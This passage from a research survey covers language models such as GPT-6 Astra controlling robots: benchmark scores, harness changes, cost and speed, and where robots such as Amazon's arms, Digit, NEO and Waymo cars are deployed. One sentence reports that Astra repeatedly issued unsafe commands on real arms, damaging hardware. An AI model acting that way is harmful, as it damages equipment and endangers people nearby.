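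Astra receives no distance measurements in this set-up and has to judge distances from the pictures. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, later let it calculate them by writing and running code. If the camera is at point $p$, a pixel corresponds to a line of sight in direction $d$, and the table is at height $h$, then the line meets the table at

$$q = p + \frac{h - p_z}{d_z}\,d.$$

In one trial, the camera was 52.6 centimetres above the table. For a pixel on a test tube, Astra's code returned a point 22.8 centimetres to the left of the camera, and the gripper's next target was within half a centimetre of that point, measured in the same direction. An error of one pixel column shifts the point by about 2.3 millimetres, which is harmless when picking up a tube but could be too much when fitting it into a tight hole. The wrist cameras can provide a closer view.

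### Loose placement and tight fits

The clearest contrast comes from RoboCurve's trials on two real arms, which the Chinese outlet 虎嗅 describes in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of five other tasks on a real two-armed robot with a wheeled base. The table shows Astra's results when it was given no demonstration.

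| Task | Setting | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | Real arms | 19 of 20 | 虎嗅 |
| Fit a round puzzle piece into its recess | Real arms | 2 of 20 | 虎嗅 |
| Pick up a block and put it down | Real robot | 5 of 5 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Fit a block into a close-fitting cup | Real robot | 2 of 5 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Pour the objects in a cup into a drawer | Real robot | 2 of 5 | Zhou and colleagues |
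| Swap the fruit and vegetables on a shelf | Real robot | 1 of 5 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Grasp a mango next to a peach | Real robot | 0 of 5 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Open-ended tasks in RoboDojo | Simulation | 31% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Precision tasks in RoboDojo | Simulation | 4% | Zhang and colleagues |

In many of the puzzle trials, Astra found the piece, gripped its knob and carried it to the recess, but could not get it in. The mango was too long for the gripper, so the robot had to grasp it across its shorter side while avoiding the peach. With only five attempts, a robot with a true success rate above 40% could still fail every time.

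Astra and the specialised policies had almost opposite strengths in RoboDojo. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of trials, while the best specialised policy did so in under 5%. But it built a tower in 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best specialised policy.

Astra coped well with changes to a scene. Modest changes of viewpoint in LIBERO-Plus had cut the success rates of narrowly trained VLAs to below 30%, but Zhou and colleagues found that Astra completed 83.5% of 400 trials on that benchmark, about the published figure for π0.5. It had not been trained on those scenes, but its input included a demonstration. Zhang and colleagues turned the camera pictures upside down on eight pickup tasks that Astra had already solved, and it solved all eight again. When they added a random shift of about 10 centimetres to every movement, it still solved three of the eight,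 because it could see the error and try again.

Zhang and colleagues also tried real arms, but stopped after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged the hardware.

### How much depended on the connecting software

Wang and colleagues suspected that much of Astra's weakness came from its harness, the software between the model and the robot. They changed Zhang and colleagues' harness one part at a time and tested each version on 111 episodes covering all 42 RoboDojo tasks. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

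| Change, each added to the ones above | Overall score | Score on precision tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 29.7 | 12.7 |
| Keep every picture from the attempt, not just the last two sets | 34.7 | 9.4 |
| Stop each movement after 0.8 seconds and look again | 38.0 | 25.0 |
| Report how far the fingers closed and how hard they press | 39.8 | 19.7 |
| Add an estimate of depth, computed from the pictures | 42.4 | 20.6 |
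| Let Astra run code, and lift the limit of 100 decisions | 50.3 | 29.1 |

The share of episodes the model fully completed rose from 22.5% to 43.3%, although the model itself stayed the same. The precision scores go up and down partly because each version ran only once. Even so, the final score of 29.1 is about as high as the best specialised policies had achieved by September.

Stopping early helped because the path planner occasionally produced a wild movement, which the original harness completed before Astra saw anything. This fault came from conventional software, but it lowered Astra's original scores.

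The depth estimates were wrong by tens of centimetres but nearly always right about which surface was closer. Knowing the order was apparently enough to help, since Astra closed its gripper on nothing 16 times in 42 episodes, down from 41 times. Of the more elaborate aids, computed suggestions for where to grip an object did not raise the score, and replacing plain coordinates with named skills such as "pick" and "handover" lowered it.

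In a first round of one episode per task, half of the 42 tasks still scored below 50. Wang and colleagues watched the recordings of those tasks and found plans that did not suit the arm in eight. For example, one task requires the robot to turn over a mahjong tile and add it to a row. One arm cannot do both, but Astra's plan did not include passing the tile to the other arm. There were unintended collisions in six tasks, and objects slipped from the gripper in another six. In five tasks, the instructions or the scoring seemed to be at fault.

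### Direct control, written programs and ready-made skills

A language model can also contribute to robot control without steering the robot. Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, compared three arrangements on a two-armed robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports the results. The test used 20 fixed scenes at each of two difficulty levels. The easier level had one object and one container. The harder one had three objects and two containers, and the robot had to put a named object into the right container.

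In the first arrangement, Astra wrote a conventional control program that located objects with a separate vision model, built a 3D scene and planned a path. The program succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones. When Astra steered the robot directly, it succeeded in 90% of the harder scenes. With 20 scenes, so large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When Astra chose from a list of preset motions using text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of the easier scenes.

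The written program almost always failed on unusual shapes such as clamps. According to Toropov, this is because such a program has to account for every special case in advance, even if a language model writes it. Open-world operation poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. A model that processes each new picture can respond to a clamp that nobody planned for.

Ready-made skills can work better than Toloka's preset motions did. Huh and colleagues, from Stanford and Caltech, used them in HomeBody, where Astra controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen that was new to the system. The robot first explored the room, and Astra chose where it should stand and look. Astra then built a simulated copy of the kitchen from the video, depth images and laser scans the robot collected. During later tasks, this copy and the stored pictures served as a memory of whatever was out of view.

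In one demonstration, someone asked for their medicine without saying where it was. HomeBody found the right drawer in its stored pictures, walked there, opened it by hooking the handle and stepping backwards, and handed over the medicine. In another, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled cartons. HomeBody's skills work on any target that Astra selects, adjust using camera feedback, and return a result showing whether they worked, which may explain why they did better than a fixed list of motions. The demonstrations show that the system can do such jobs, but not how often it would succeed.

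Another option is to pair Astra with a trained robot policy. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), π0.5 proposed each movement, and Astra could accept or replace it.

| Simulated test | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten two-armed RoboDojo tasks, success rate | 26% | 16% (published result) | 48% |
| Ten mostly simple one-armed tasks, success rate | 98% | 36% | 92% |
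| Ten tasks with five-fingered hands, score out of 100 | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

The pair did best in the first and third rows, where π0.5 had already trained on the tasks. In those rows π0.5 supplied most of the movement, and Astra generated or corrected only 14% and 12% of the steps. In the second row, π0.5 had not trained on the tasks, so its proposals were often poor, and Astra did slightly better alone. Robot data was therefore most valuable for tasks with two arms or many fingers, and added nothing when a single gripper had to pick up an object and put it down.

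### Newer models and a simulated humanoid

These results are for the September version of Astra, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in November. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a follow-up to the company's October trials with physical robot arms, tested the new models on a simulated G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts at each of the same tasks, in scenes with new rooms, layouts and lighting.

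| Model | Score out of 100 | Fully successful attempts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

On every attempt, every model tested walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. GPT-6.2 Astra also made no mistakes on a toy piano or an abacus, or when fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But across all models and 90 attempts, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no attempt finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

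The fitted part is notable because precision was Astra's weak point in September. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds the same improvement across many benchmarks. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, rates systems by their odds of outscoring one another on the same test. The leading system's odds on precision tasks did not measurably improve in the year to August 2026, but rose 21-fold in the following three months. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 now hold the top two places in Playground's overall index, ahead of every specialised robot model.

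### Is the world model too coarse?

A popular explanation for the September results is that language models have only a coarse world model, which lacks the detail about forces and fine geometry needed for contact. If so, they should be good at recognising objects and placing them loosely, but poor at handling tight fits, awkward grasps and soft materials. Astra's results closely matched this prediction.

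In three examples, Zhou and colleagues found that Astra's depth estimates were off by an average of about 2 to 4 centimetres. Errors of that size would be tolerable when dropping a block 3 centimetres wide into a bowl 15 centimetres across, because the block can land up to 6 centimetres off centre and still fall in. They would be too large for fitting a puzzle piece with 1 millimetre of space around it. Looking again after each movement reduces such errors, but only as far as they are visible in the camera images.

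Part of the pattern, however, comes from missing information. Zhou and colleagues tested Astra on five simulated tasks that depend on touch, such as plugging in an HDMI cable. It succeeded 14% of the time with camera pictures alone, and 50% of the time when it also received the measured contact forces as numbers. Astra could evidently use the force readings once it had them, for example by backing off when the force jumped and trying a different angle. Wang and colleagues' changes to the harness support the same explanation, since most of them gave Astra more information, or gave it sooner, without teaching it any physics.

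Other failures do look like a lack of knowledge. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulated trials, Astra had to put a bowl in a drawer, but it opened the drawer first, which blocked its way to the bowl. On the real robot, it gripped a block well but turned the wrist inward to the joint's limit, which made the next step impossible. In both cases, Astra failed to predict how its action would limit what it could do next, a mistake that better cameras would not have prevented. Zhou and colleagues built a test around such cases, with easy instructions and difficult movements, and Astra passed 4 of 36 trials. A single demonstration often helped, and on the real robot it raised the number of successes from 10 to 20 out of 25.

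The coarse-model explanation is therefore right about one part of the problem, the difficulty of foreseeing the consequences of contact and movement. It described Astra in September better than it describes Astra's successor, which could fit a part onto a cart after five practice attempts. Results with soft materials still support the explanation. In the Galbot Team's test of folding clothes, Astra scored 40 out of 100 by itself and 100 when used with π0.5, which had trained on the task.

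### Speed and cost

Slow thinking is a separate limitation from a lack of skill, and simulators can help distinguish the two. In RoboDojo, time passes only while the robot moves, so Astra can think without a time limit between movements. Its failures there cannot come from thinking time, although it may still react too late to something that changes during a movement.

Walking shows both limitations. 虎嗅 describes an attempt to have Astra set the joint positions of a simulated four-legged robot 50 times a second, or once every 20 milliseconds. Astra takes seconds to answer, so the simulation had to pause before every command, and 250 answers produced about 5 seconds of walking. The Galbot Team tested Astra on a simulated obstacle course, where a 30-second run took 250 answers at about 40 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes. None of the five attempts reached the goal even though the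 simulation paused for each answer, so a faster Astra would still have failed.

Astra did better when a trained controller kept the body balanced and Astra chose only where to go and what to do. In this setup, it beat published results from specially trained systems on 13 of 30 simulated humanoid tasks.

A robot arm at a table can usually wait, so in manipulation the delay slows the task without necessarily making it fail. In Zhou and colleagues' trials, a RoboDojo episode took 28 minutes on average, more than ten times as long as with a family of specialised policies. Some real-robot attempts took about 20 minutes because of repeated corrections. A robot tidying an empty kitchen overnight could work this slowly, but one catching a glass or working next to a person could not.

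Cost is the other constraint. Toropov put it at about $5 per attempt. Wang and colleagues' best version cost at least $12.53, because the model has to reprocess the whole history of the attempt before every decision. Playground reports that on the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, the top language model finishes one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. That is roughly 3 minutes and $11.50 per attempt, so most of the time and money goes on failures. If progress continues at the pace of the past three months, Playground expects the success rate to reach nine in ten within a year, which would cut the cost to about $12 per completed task at current prices. At the slower pace of the past two years, the success rate would be about one in four. The faster forecast has weak support because it extrapolates a trend that started in September.

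### Whether robots still need their own models

Some researchers expect general models to take over robotics entirely. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could well handle both the reasoning and the movement. The argument is that every improvement in general ability has so far brought better robot control. Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding skill and robot skill across 21 language models, so a laboratory that improves its coding model could get a better robot controller without trying to build one. Some founders of robotics companies see this as a serious threat. In *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子*, the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) quotes Zhu Zheng, whose company builds world models, as saying that specialised firms may have only a year or two to prove themselves.

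Others think that skill in physical contact has to come from robots. Xu Huazhe, founder of another robotics company, tested Astra soon after its release. It could pick up a single chopstick, turn it and hand it over, but could not push things with it, stack boxes or fold clothes. Xu called complex physical interaction the "last stronghold" of companies like his. Their advantage has since narrowed a little, as Astra has stacked blocks and sometimes folded clothes in simulation.

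Training on robot data does not guarantee fine motor skill either. According to 虎嗅, Physical Intelligence found that its robot model could easily pick up a screwdriver but needed further trial-and-error training on the robot before it could line the tool up with a small screw quickly and accurately. Tasks that involve contact may require practice on the task itself, whatever kind of model controls the robot.

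The disagreement is partly about how the newest models became so good at controlling robots. GPT-6.2 Astra scores far higher on Playground's index than its coding skill would predict, a gap equivalent to multiplying its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Gemini 4 Carbon improved a great deal at coding but only slightly at robot control. Playground concludes that some laboratories now train their models specifically for robots, though it admits that public results cannot establish this. If it is right, the November results are weaker evidence than the September ones that general training is enough. According to 澎湃新闻, Wang Qian, who heads a Chinese robotics company, argued at a conference in September 2026 that if OpenAI or Anthropic enter the field, they too will have to collect physical data, build simulators and deal with hardware, which would make each of them just another robotics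 company.

A general model might not replace every specialised one even if it matched them all in skill. Zeyu Shen of Princeton pointed out to Williams that Astra is far too large to run on the robot. A humanoid that depends on Astra would still need a small onboard model in case the internet connection fails.

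## Where robots work today and what limits them there

The robots in these trials worked for minutes or hours with researchers nearby. A deployed robot has to justify its cost for months, and its owner can switch it off if it doesn't, so the places where robots stay in use are also evidence of what they can do. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, is the broadest survey of these places and grades 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation.

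Each task received one of five grades, based on the robot that did it best, humanoid or otherwise. The grade reflects the robot's reliability, speed, cost and transfer (whether it still succeeds with new objects or in new places). Machines that follow a script or a remote operator were left out, which excludes most industrial robots now in use.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | In commercial use, with proven economic value | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |
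| Pilot deployment | In real use, within a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills shown, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in lab | Single skills shown, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
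| Early research | Only fragments of the task shown | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

All three navigation tasks are in the top two grades, but only one of the eleven other tasks is. Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomy works where the environment is "controlled or forgiving". These are separate conditions. A warehouse is controlled because its owner can design it around the robot. Nobody controls the seabed, but it is forgiving for a small submarine filming a pipeline, which can drift a little without hitting anything.

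Some of the gap comes from how Rivière and Denain defined the tasks. The underwater task excludes handling objects, while the cooking task requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, a standard they admit is harder than the one for furniture. In a few cases they also infer that a machine is highly reliable from the fact that customers keep using it. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since a customer might put up with a submarine that often fails if the alternative is a team of divers.

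The review, published in February 2026, found no indication that Figure's humanoid could tidy a room outside a controlled setting. That is no longer true. In the autumn, Figure took Helix 2.5 into thirty unfamiliar homes, and GPT-6 Astra controlled robot arms in a separate trial. Neither trial was a deployment, so they give no reason to move a household task into the top two grades.

### Why crossing a room is easier than picking up a glass

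Rivière and Denain give three reasons why navigation is ahead of manipulation. First, small position errors rarely cause failures in navigation. In their example, a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Second, a navigating robot has no contact forces to manage. Third, navigation skills learned in simulation transfer to the real world more reliably.

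Grasping an object can leave much less room for error than driving through a doorway. A robot 60 centimetres wide has 15 centimetres to spare on each side of a 90-centimetre doorway. A gripper that opens to 10 centimetres has 1.5 centimetres to spare on each side of a glass 7 centimetres wide. With a 10-centimetre error, the robot still clears the doorway, but the gripper's finger hits the glass.

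Navigation also gives a robot more chances to detect an error before it matters. A wheeled robot drifting left has several seconds to detect the door frame getting closer. If it can't determine what to do next, it can usually stop, and an indoor delivery robot stopped in a corridor at worst gets in people's way.

Speed reduces a robot's tolerance for position errors. A car 2.1 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 70 centimetres of clearance on each side, far more than any gripper has. But at 50 km/h, a heading error of 3 degrees moves the car about 73 centimetres sideways in a second. It can tolerate errors of centimetres only if it corrects them within a fraction of a second, and other road users can take away the clearance at any moment. This is why driverless cars took much longer to arrive than warehouse carriers, even though both mostly have to avoid touching things.

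### Amazon's arms and the items they decline

Amazon automated carrying in its warehouses without solving grasping. After it bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012, low mobile robots began carrying whole shelving units to workers, who still took out each item by hand. In 2015, Amazon invited research teams to try grasping with robots. The best robot sorted about 30 items an hour and failed on 16%, while a person can do a harder version of the job at about 400 items an hour with minimal errors, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016).

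By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, but only a few thousand of them were arms that handle goods or packages, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), which is based on an interview with a vice president of Amazon's robotics business. The company expected to more than double the number of arms during 2026.

Some of those arms are useful despite a modest success rate. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Robin arms, which lift packages one by one out of a pile, were handling up to 6 million packages a day. According to 虎嗅网, their pick success rate rose from 92.28% to 93.73% with a model trained on the arms' own records to predict which grasps would hold. Across 6 million packages, that gain would prevent about 87,000 failed picks a day. A robot that still fails on one pick in 16 would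 be useless for handling wine glasses, but a package that slips back onto the pile can usually be picked up again.

Vulcan has the harder job of taking single products out of crowded fabric bins, including bins about 2.4 metres up that workers can reach only by ladder. Amazon limits the task by keeping people out of the arm's zone and by having software decide whether to attempt each request. From January to March 2025, Vulcan attempted 5,157 extractions and succeeded in 4,690, or 90.9%. The system passed about 19.4% of requests to a person without attempting them because it found no workable plan.

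If 19.4% of requests dropped out before Vulcan attempted a pick, its 5,157 attempts came from about 6,400 requests, and the arm fulfilled about 73% of those. According to 虎嗅网, a failed pick can send the whole shelving unit on another trip through the warehouse, which adds to the traffic on the floor.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Epoch's grade. Rivière and Denain classified warehouse picking as being in production deployment, which they define as requiring over 99% reliability, and they believe from interviews with roboticists that such deployments exceed that threshold. The roboticists may have been describing later versions of Vulcan, which was in beta in early 2025, or simpler machines such as Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads cardboard boxes from containers. They may also have measured reliability differently, for example by how rarely an arm drops or breaks items. An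 arm could score 99% on that measure even if it hands a quarter of its requests to people.

Amazon's stowing robot does the reverse job of putting new stock into the bins. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, report that it had made over 500,000 placements in a working warehouse, at human speed and packing density. A single warehouse can hold more than a million different products, and new ones arrive constantly, so the system cannot rely on knowing their properties. Its designers kept the task manageable in other ways:

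- A person looks at every item first, removes damaged goods and ineligible ones such as liquids, and places the rest on a conveyor. One person feeds three robots. If each robot runs at its design rate of 300 items an hour, that person handles one item every four seconds.
- The target was to stow 80% of the items in the warehouse, which leaves the most awkward fifth to people.
- Each robot has up to 32 items waiting in a rack and a wall of bins in front of it. Software predicts the risk and duration of each pairing, and the robot carries out the promising ones.
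- The hand is nothing like a human one. It has two paddles with built-in conveyor belts, which feed the item into the bin, and a thin aluminium plank for pushing aside what is already there.

The third measure may be the most important, because a household robot asked to put away a particular jug cannot choose an easier one.

The stowing robot also needs more than a coarse world model. Its cameras map each bin through the elastic bands that hold the goods in. Hudson and colleagues write that even an accurate map isn't enough, because the robot must account for how much room it could make by squeezing the contents together. Other models, trained on large numbers of real attempts, therefore predict the available space and the chance of success. When a prediction is wrong, force sensors detect that the contents won't move any further, and the item can go back to the rack.

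In October 2025 Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several arms at once. Amazon no longer uses it in operations but will keep using the underlying technology, according to a note added in February 2026 to the announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). On 5 December 2026, HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* listed news of a 62-billion-parameter Amazon robot model running on 500 robots. The model is more than four times the size of DreamZero. Five hundred robots would be a noticeable share of Amazon's arms but a negligible share of its mobile carriers.

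### Folding the same towel 200,000 times

A robot can handle soft materials commercially if they are all alike. DYNA Robotics, which sells folding robots to laundries, had its model fold more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4%. DYNA's robot then folded over 200,000 towels at Monster Laundry for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Rivière and Denain call this the strongest evidence of sustained real-world folding.

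The robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds. This was reported as roughly 60% of human speed, which implies that a person takes about a minute per napkin. Most people can fold one much faster, so either the fold was elaborate or the reported figure overstates the robot's relative speed.

DYNA and its clients give the robot only towels and napkins and leave the rest of the laundry to people. This limit on items matters more than the building. DYNA's robots have also folded in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall, so the company could probably install one in another laundry without starting over. The consequences of failure are small. One rejected towel in a hundred comes to about 2,000 over the three months, and a worker can refold each in seconds.

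The success rate drops quickly as clothing becomes more varied. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, which also take its robot at least ten times as long as a person. In a stranger's home, Helix 2.5 folded all four towels from a heap and put them in the basket 62% of the time. The three results come from different robots and tests, but their order is what one would expect if variety is the main difficulty.

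In a similar case, battery maker CATL claims that its humanoid robots insert connectors into battery packs at human speed and with 99% reliability, even though the flexible cables twist and sag. But Rivière and Denain found cable work inside a PC case to be far from practical use, because the space is cramped and hard to see into. Contact alone evidently does not rule out a task, provided the robot works with the same connector in the same place all day.

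### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

The argument for humanoid robots is that they can do several jobs in a building made for people, without the custom machinery that Amazon built. Agility Robotics, an Oregon company that makes a two-legged robot called Digit, joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on 5 November 2026. The merger behind the listing raised about $465 million before expenses, including $201 million from an investment led by the manufacturer Foxconn, according to *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026).

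The business so far is small. Agility had revenue of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of nearly $140 million, according to company documents cited in Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). It also has more than $300 million in conditional orders for 1,000 fifth-generation Digit robots, on three-year contracts at $100,000 per robot per year. EconoTimes' *Agility Robotics Starts Nasdaq Trading After $465 Million Raise* (2026) reports that the first customers will get access to this generation in 2027. At the contract price, Agility's 2025 revenue equals one year's fees for 18 robots.

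Customers for Agility's humanoid robot, Digit, include the warehouse operator GXO and the farm-equipment maker AGCO, which plans to use it on the production floor of a 79-year-old factory in Kansas. An old factory is a fairer test of humanoid robots than a new warehouse because nobody designed it for robots. But the jobs are short and repetitive, such as feeding material into a machine or moving items into a tote. The customer chooses the job and the route, and Agility decides what the robot does when something goes wrong.

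Digit's response to a safety situation it can't interpret is unusually well-defined for a humanoid. According to *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026), the robot puts down its load and squats in a seated position. Workers can also press an emergency stop on a tablet mounted on the robot. Squatting is the nearest equivalent to a car's pulling over, because a humanoid can't freeze in mid-step. The response depends on Digit detecting that it can't interpret the situation and on having a clear patch of floor for the load, which is usually available in a marked warehouse aisle but not on a staircase at home.

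Sales figures don't show that humanoids have moved beyond bounded settings. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, and over 38,000 in the year to that point, according to HumanoidMegaHub. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. People come and go freely in these places, but a robot that greets them may have hardly anything to pick up, and a failed greeting does no harm.

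### A home robot with a person behind it

1X sells its humanoid robot, NEO, for use in homes, the most open setting of all. NEO costs $20,000, or about $500 a month. When 1X opened orders in October 2025, it planned to have employees operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. The owner would book a session, and a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset would see through NEO's cameras and move its arms. Owners could mark parts of the house as off limits.

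1X's NEO robot works autonomously only on the chores 1X lists as learned, and only in rooms the owner allows. Teleoperators handle other chores. A robot sold on these terms can be useful in almost any home, but its presence there is not evidence that its software can operate the robot there unaided. Rivière and Denain judged that a demonstration of NEO watering plants did not appear to be autonomous.

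Human help of this kind is expensive. Suppose an operator costs $20 an hour and controls one robot at a time. A $500 monthly subscription would then pay for 25 hours of help, less than an hour a day, and leave nothing for the robot. The arrangement makes commercial sense only if the operator's share of the work shrinks. Each session could help with that by producing a recording of the chore in the kind of home where the robot has to do it. But each session also lets a stranger see inside the home, including the bedroom, and some buyers will refuse that at any price.

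Loki Robotics has used the same approach in easier surroundings, with cleaning robots on campuses and in offices. It claims to have run eight-hour shifts for more than six months, and notes that many unusual cases needed teleoperation. A cleaning robot in an empty office can wait for an operator, and the office has fewer things the owner would rather keep private.

### Robotaxis as the strongest counterexample

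Robotaxis work in places their owners don't control, sharing public streets with people who may step into the road.

Waymo's limits have widened over time. When its driverless service opened to the public in October 2020, it covered about 50 square miles of suburbs near Phoenix, with wide streets and little rain. Waymo later added the centres of San Francisco and Los Angeles, and in November 2025 it began taking the public onto freeways. By its 2026 filing in California, the main limits left were the edge of the map, which Waymo draws, and widespread snow or ice, which can lead to the service being suspended. The service also needs the state's permission to operate.

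This expansion relies on three kinds of support. The first is a map, which records lanes, kerbs, signals and crossings before the car carries passengers. The car matches its sensor readings against the map to find its position, and it can focus on whatever differs from the map, such as a row of traffic cones. The map turns part of an open environment into a closed one. Each city needs its own map, which has to be kept up to date, so a company can expand district by district but can't send a car to an unmapped area.

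Simulation supplies events too rare or too dangerous to practise. A learning policy has to be trained on the consequences of its own mistakes, as in DAgger, and a simulated car can make those mistakes without hurting anyone. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, which generates matching camera and laser data for scenes such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The simulator covers only events that someone thinks to request, and it shares the weaknesses of video models in predicting what would really happen. Rough predictions may be good enough for a car, because it should stop for an elephant well before the details of contact matter.

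The third kind of support is remote assistance, in which staff help a car when an ambiguous scene would otherwise leave it stopped. A few people can serve a large fleet, as long as the cars do not all need help at once.

That condition failed during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when the cars' requests for confirmation at dark traffic signals piled up. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, suppose each car asks one question every two hours and each answer takes a minute. The fleet then asks 500 questions an hour, and 15 people can answer 900. If a power cut makes each car ask once every half hour of driving, those 15 people can keep only 450 cars moving, while the other 550 stand in the road waiting for an answer.

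The cars could handle each junction individually, but problems arose when many of them met the same unusual event at once. A test with one car would not have revealed this. Blocked roads matter most during a power cut, when fire engines need to get through. Letting the cars cross without asking could prevent these blockages, but it would remove the check at the junctions where Waymo had thought it wise to have one.

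Waymo's self-driving cars have also had trouble with school buses. In the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, the school district of Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing such buses, some after the company had changed its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a software recall in December.

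A stopped school bus on a weekday morning is common and well within the cars' operating scope. During the power cut, the cars detected something unusual and requested help, though they did so too often. With the buses, they drove on as if they had understood the scene, triggering neither remote assistance nor a minimal risk manoeuvre. Limiting where the cars drive, or in what weather, does not protect against such errors. The harm was limited because no person or other vehicle happened to be in the way.

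Robotaxis show that embodied AI can operate without a closed set of places or people. They are much weaker evidence that robots could work in homes, because a robotaxi has one task, does it without deliberately touching anything, and can nearly always stop. Delivery robots on pavements have the same advantages and move more slowly, but like robotaxis they occasionally get stuck in the middle of a road.

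### Limits that have nothing to do with skill

A workplace may have no robots because they can't do the job or because using them isn't profitable, and outsiders can easily confuse the two reasons.

**Cost.** Customers pay Agility $100,000 a year for each Digit robot and have signed for three years, so each robot brings in $300,000. Materials for the previous generation cost $125,000 per robot. Black sees a mismatch between that figure and the annual fee, but over the full contract, materials alone do not cause Agility's loss. The loss comes from other spending, including research and the ramp-up of a factory designed for 10,000 robots a year. For the customer, the price of an hour's work depends mostly on how long the robot is busy and how fast it works. Digit runs for 90 minutes and then recharges for nine, so it can work for about 91% of a shift.

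| Use over a year | Hours of work | Cost per robot hour | Cost of what a person does in an hour, if the robot is half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-hour shift, 250 days | 1,818 | $55 | $110 |
| Two 8-hour shifts, 250 days | 3,636 | $28 | $55 |
| 20 hours a day, every day | 6,636 | $15 | $30 |

Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, which would make the figures in the last column worse. They do not consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. The table supports this for the few sites that have 20 hours of identical work. Those sites are mostly large warehouses and factories, so price alone would keep early humanoids there even if they were good at housework.

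Where robots work today, they compete with cheaper alternatives. When a task never changes, a fixed machine with no learned policy will usually outperform a robot trained to do it, as Rivière and Denain note about skills like inserting earphones into a case. A general-purpose robot therefore needs work that varies too much for a fixed machine but not too much for its own policy. At home, the alternative is a cleaner, who costs about $175 a visit in the United States. A $20,000 robot would pay for itself in a little over two years of weekly visits, provided it did everything the cleaner does.

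In some outdoor work, batteries limit a robot's range more than skill or price does. The best four-legged robots last about two hours on a charge, as do most long-endurance drones and small submarines. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough ground. In a warehouse, a charger is always nearby, and Digit's nine-minute charge takes up less than a tenth of the shift. A robot that inspects a remote power line has to save half its battery for the way back.

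**Hardware wear** becomes a bigger problem the more a robot is used. Hudson and colleagues designed their stowing robot to work more than 20 hours a day, seven days a week, without failures that shorten its life or require downtime for repairs. At 300 items an hour, 20 hours of work is 6,000 cycles a day, so a part that fails on average once in a million cycles would stop the robot about every five and a half months. In a home, at 100 grasps a day, the same part would last about 27 years, although a household has no technician on site to repair whatever fails sooner.

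Liability is harder to measure, but it shapes several of the boundaries above. If Vulcan crushes a box of biscuits, Amazon has damaged its own stock, and the robot can't injure a worker because there are no people in its zone. But a robot that breaks a customer's vase or trips a visitor harms somebody who never agreed to the risk. Liability may also explain the rule that keeps liquids away from the stowing robot. The gripper could presumably hold a bottle of shampoo as well as it holds a box, but a leak could spoil a bin full of other products.

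Political restrictions can also keep working robots out of a market. China shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, and the US Federal Communications Commission has put Chinese robots on its import ban list, according to Black. An American factory may therefore lack humanoids because it cannot buy the cheapest ones.

### What the record of deployments leaves out

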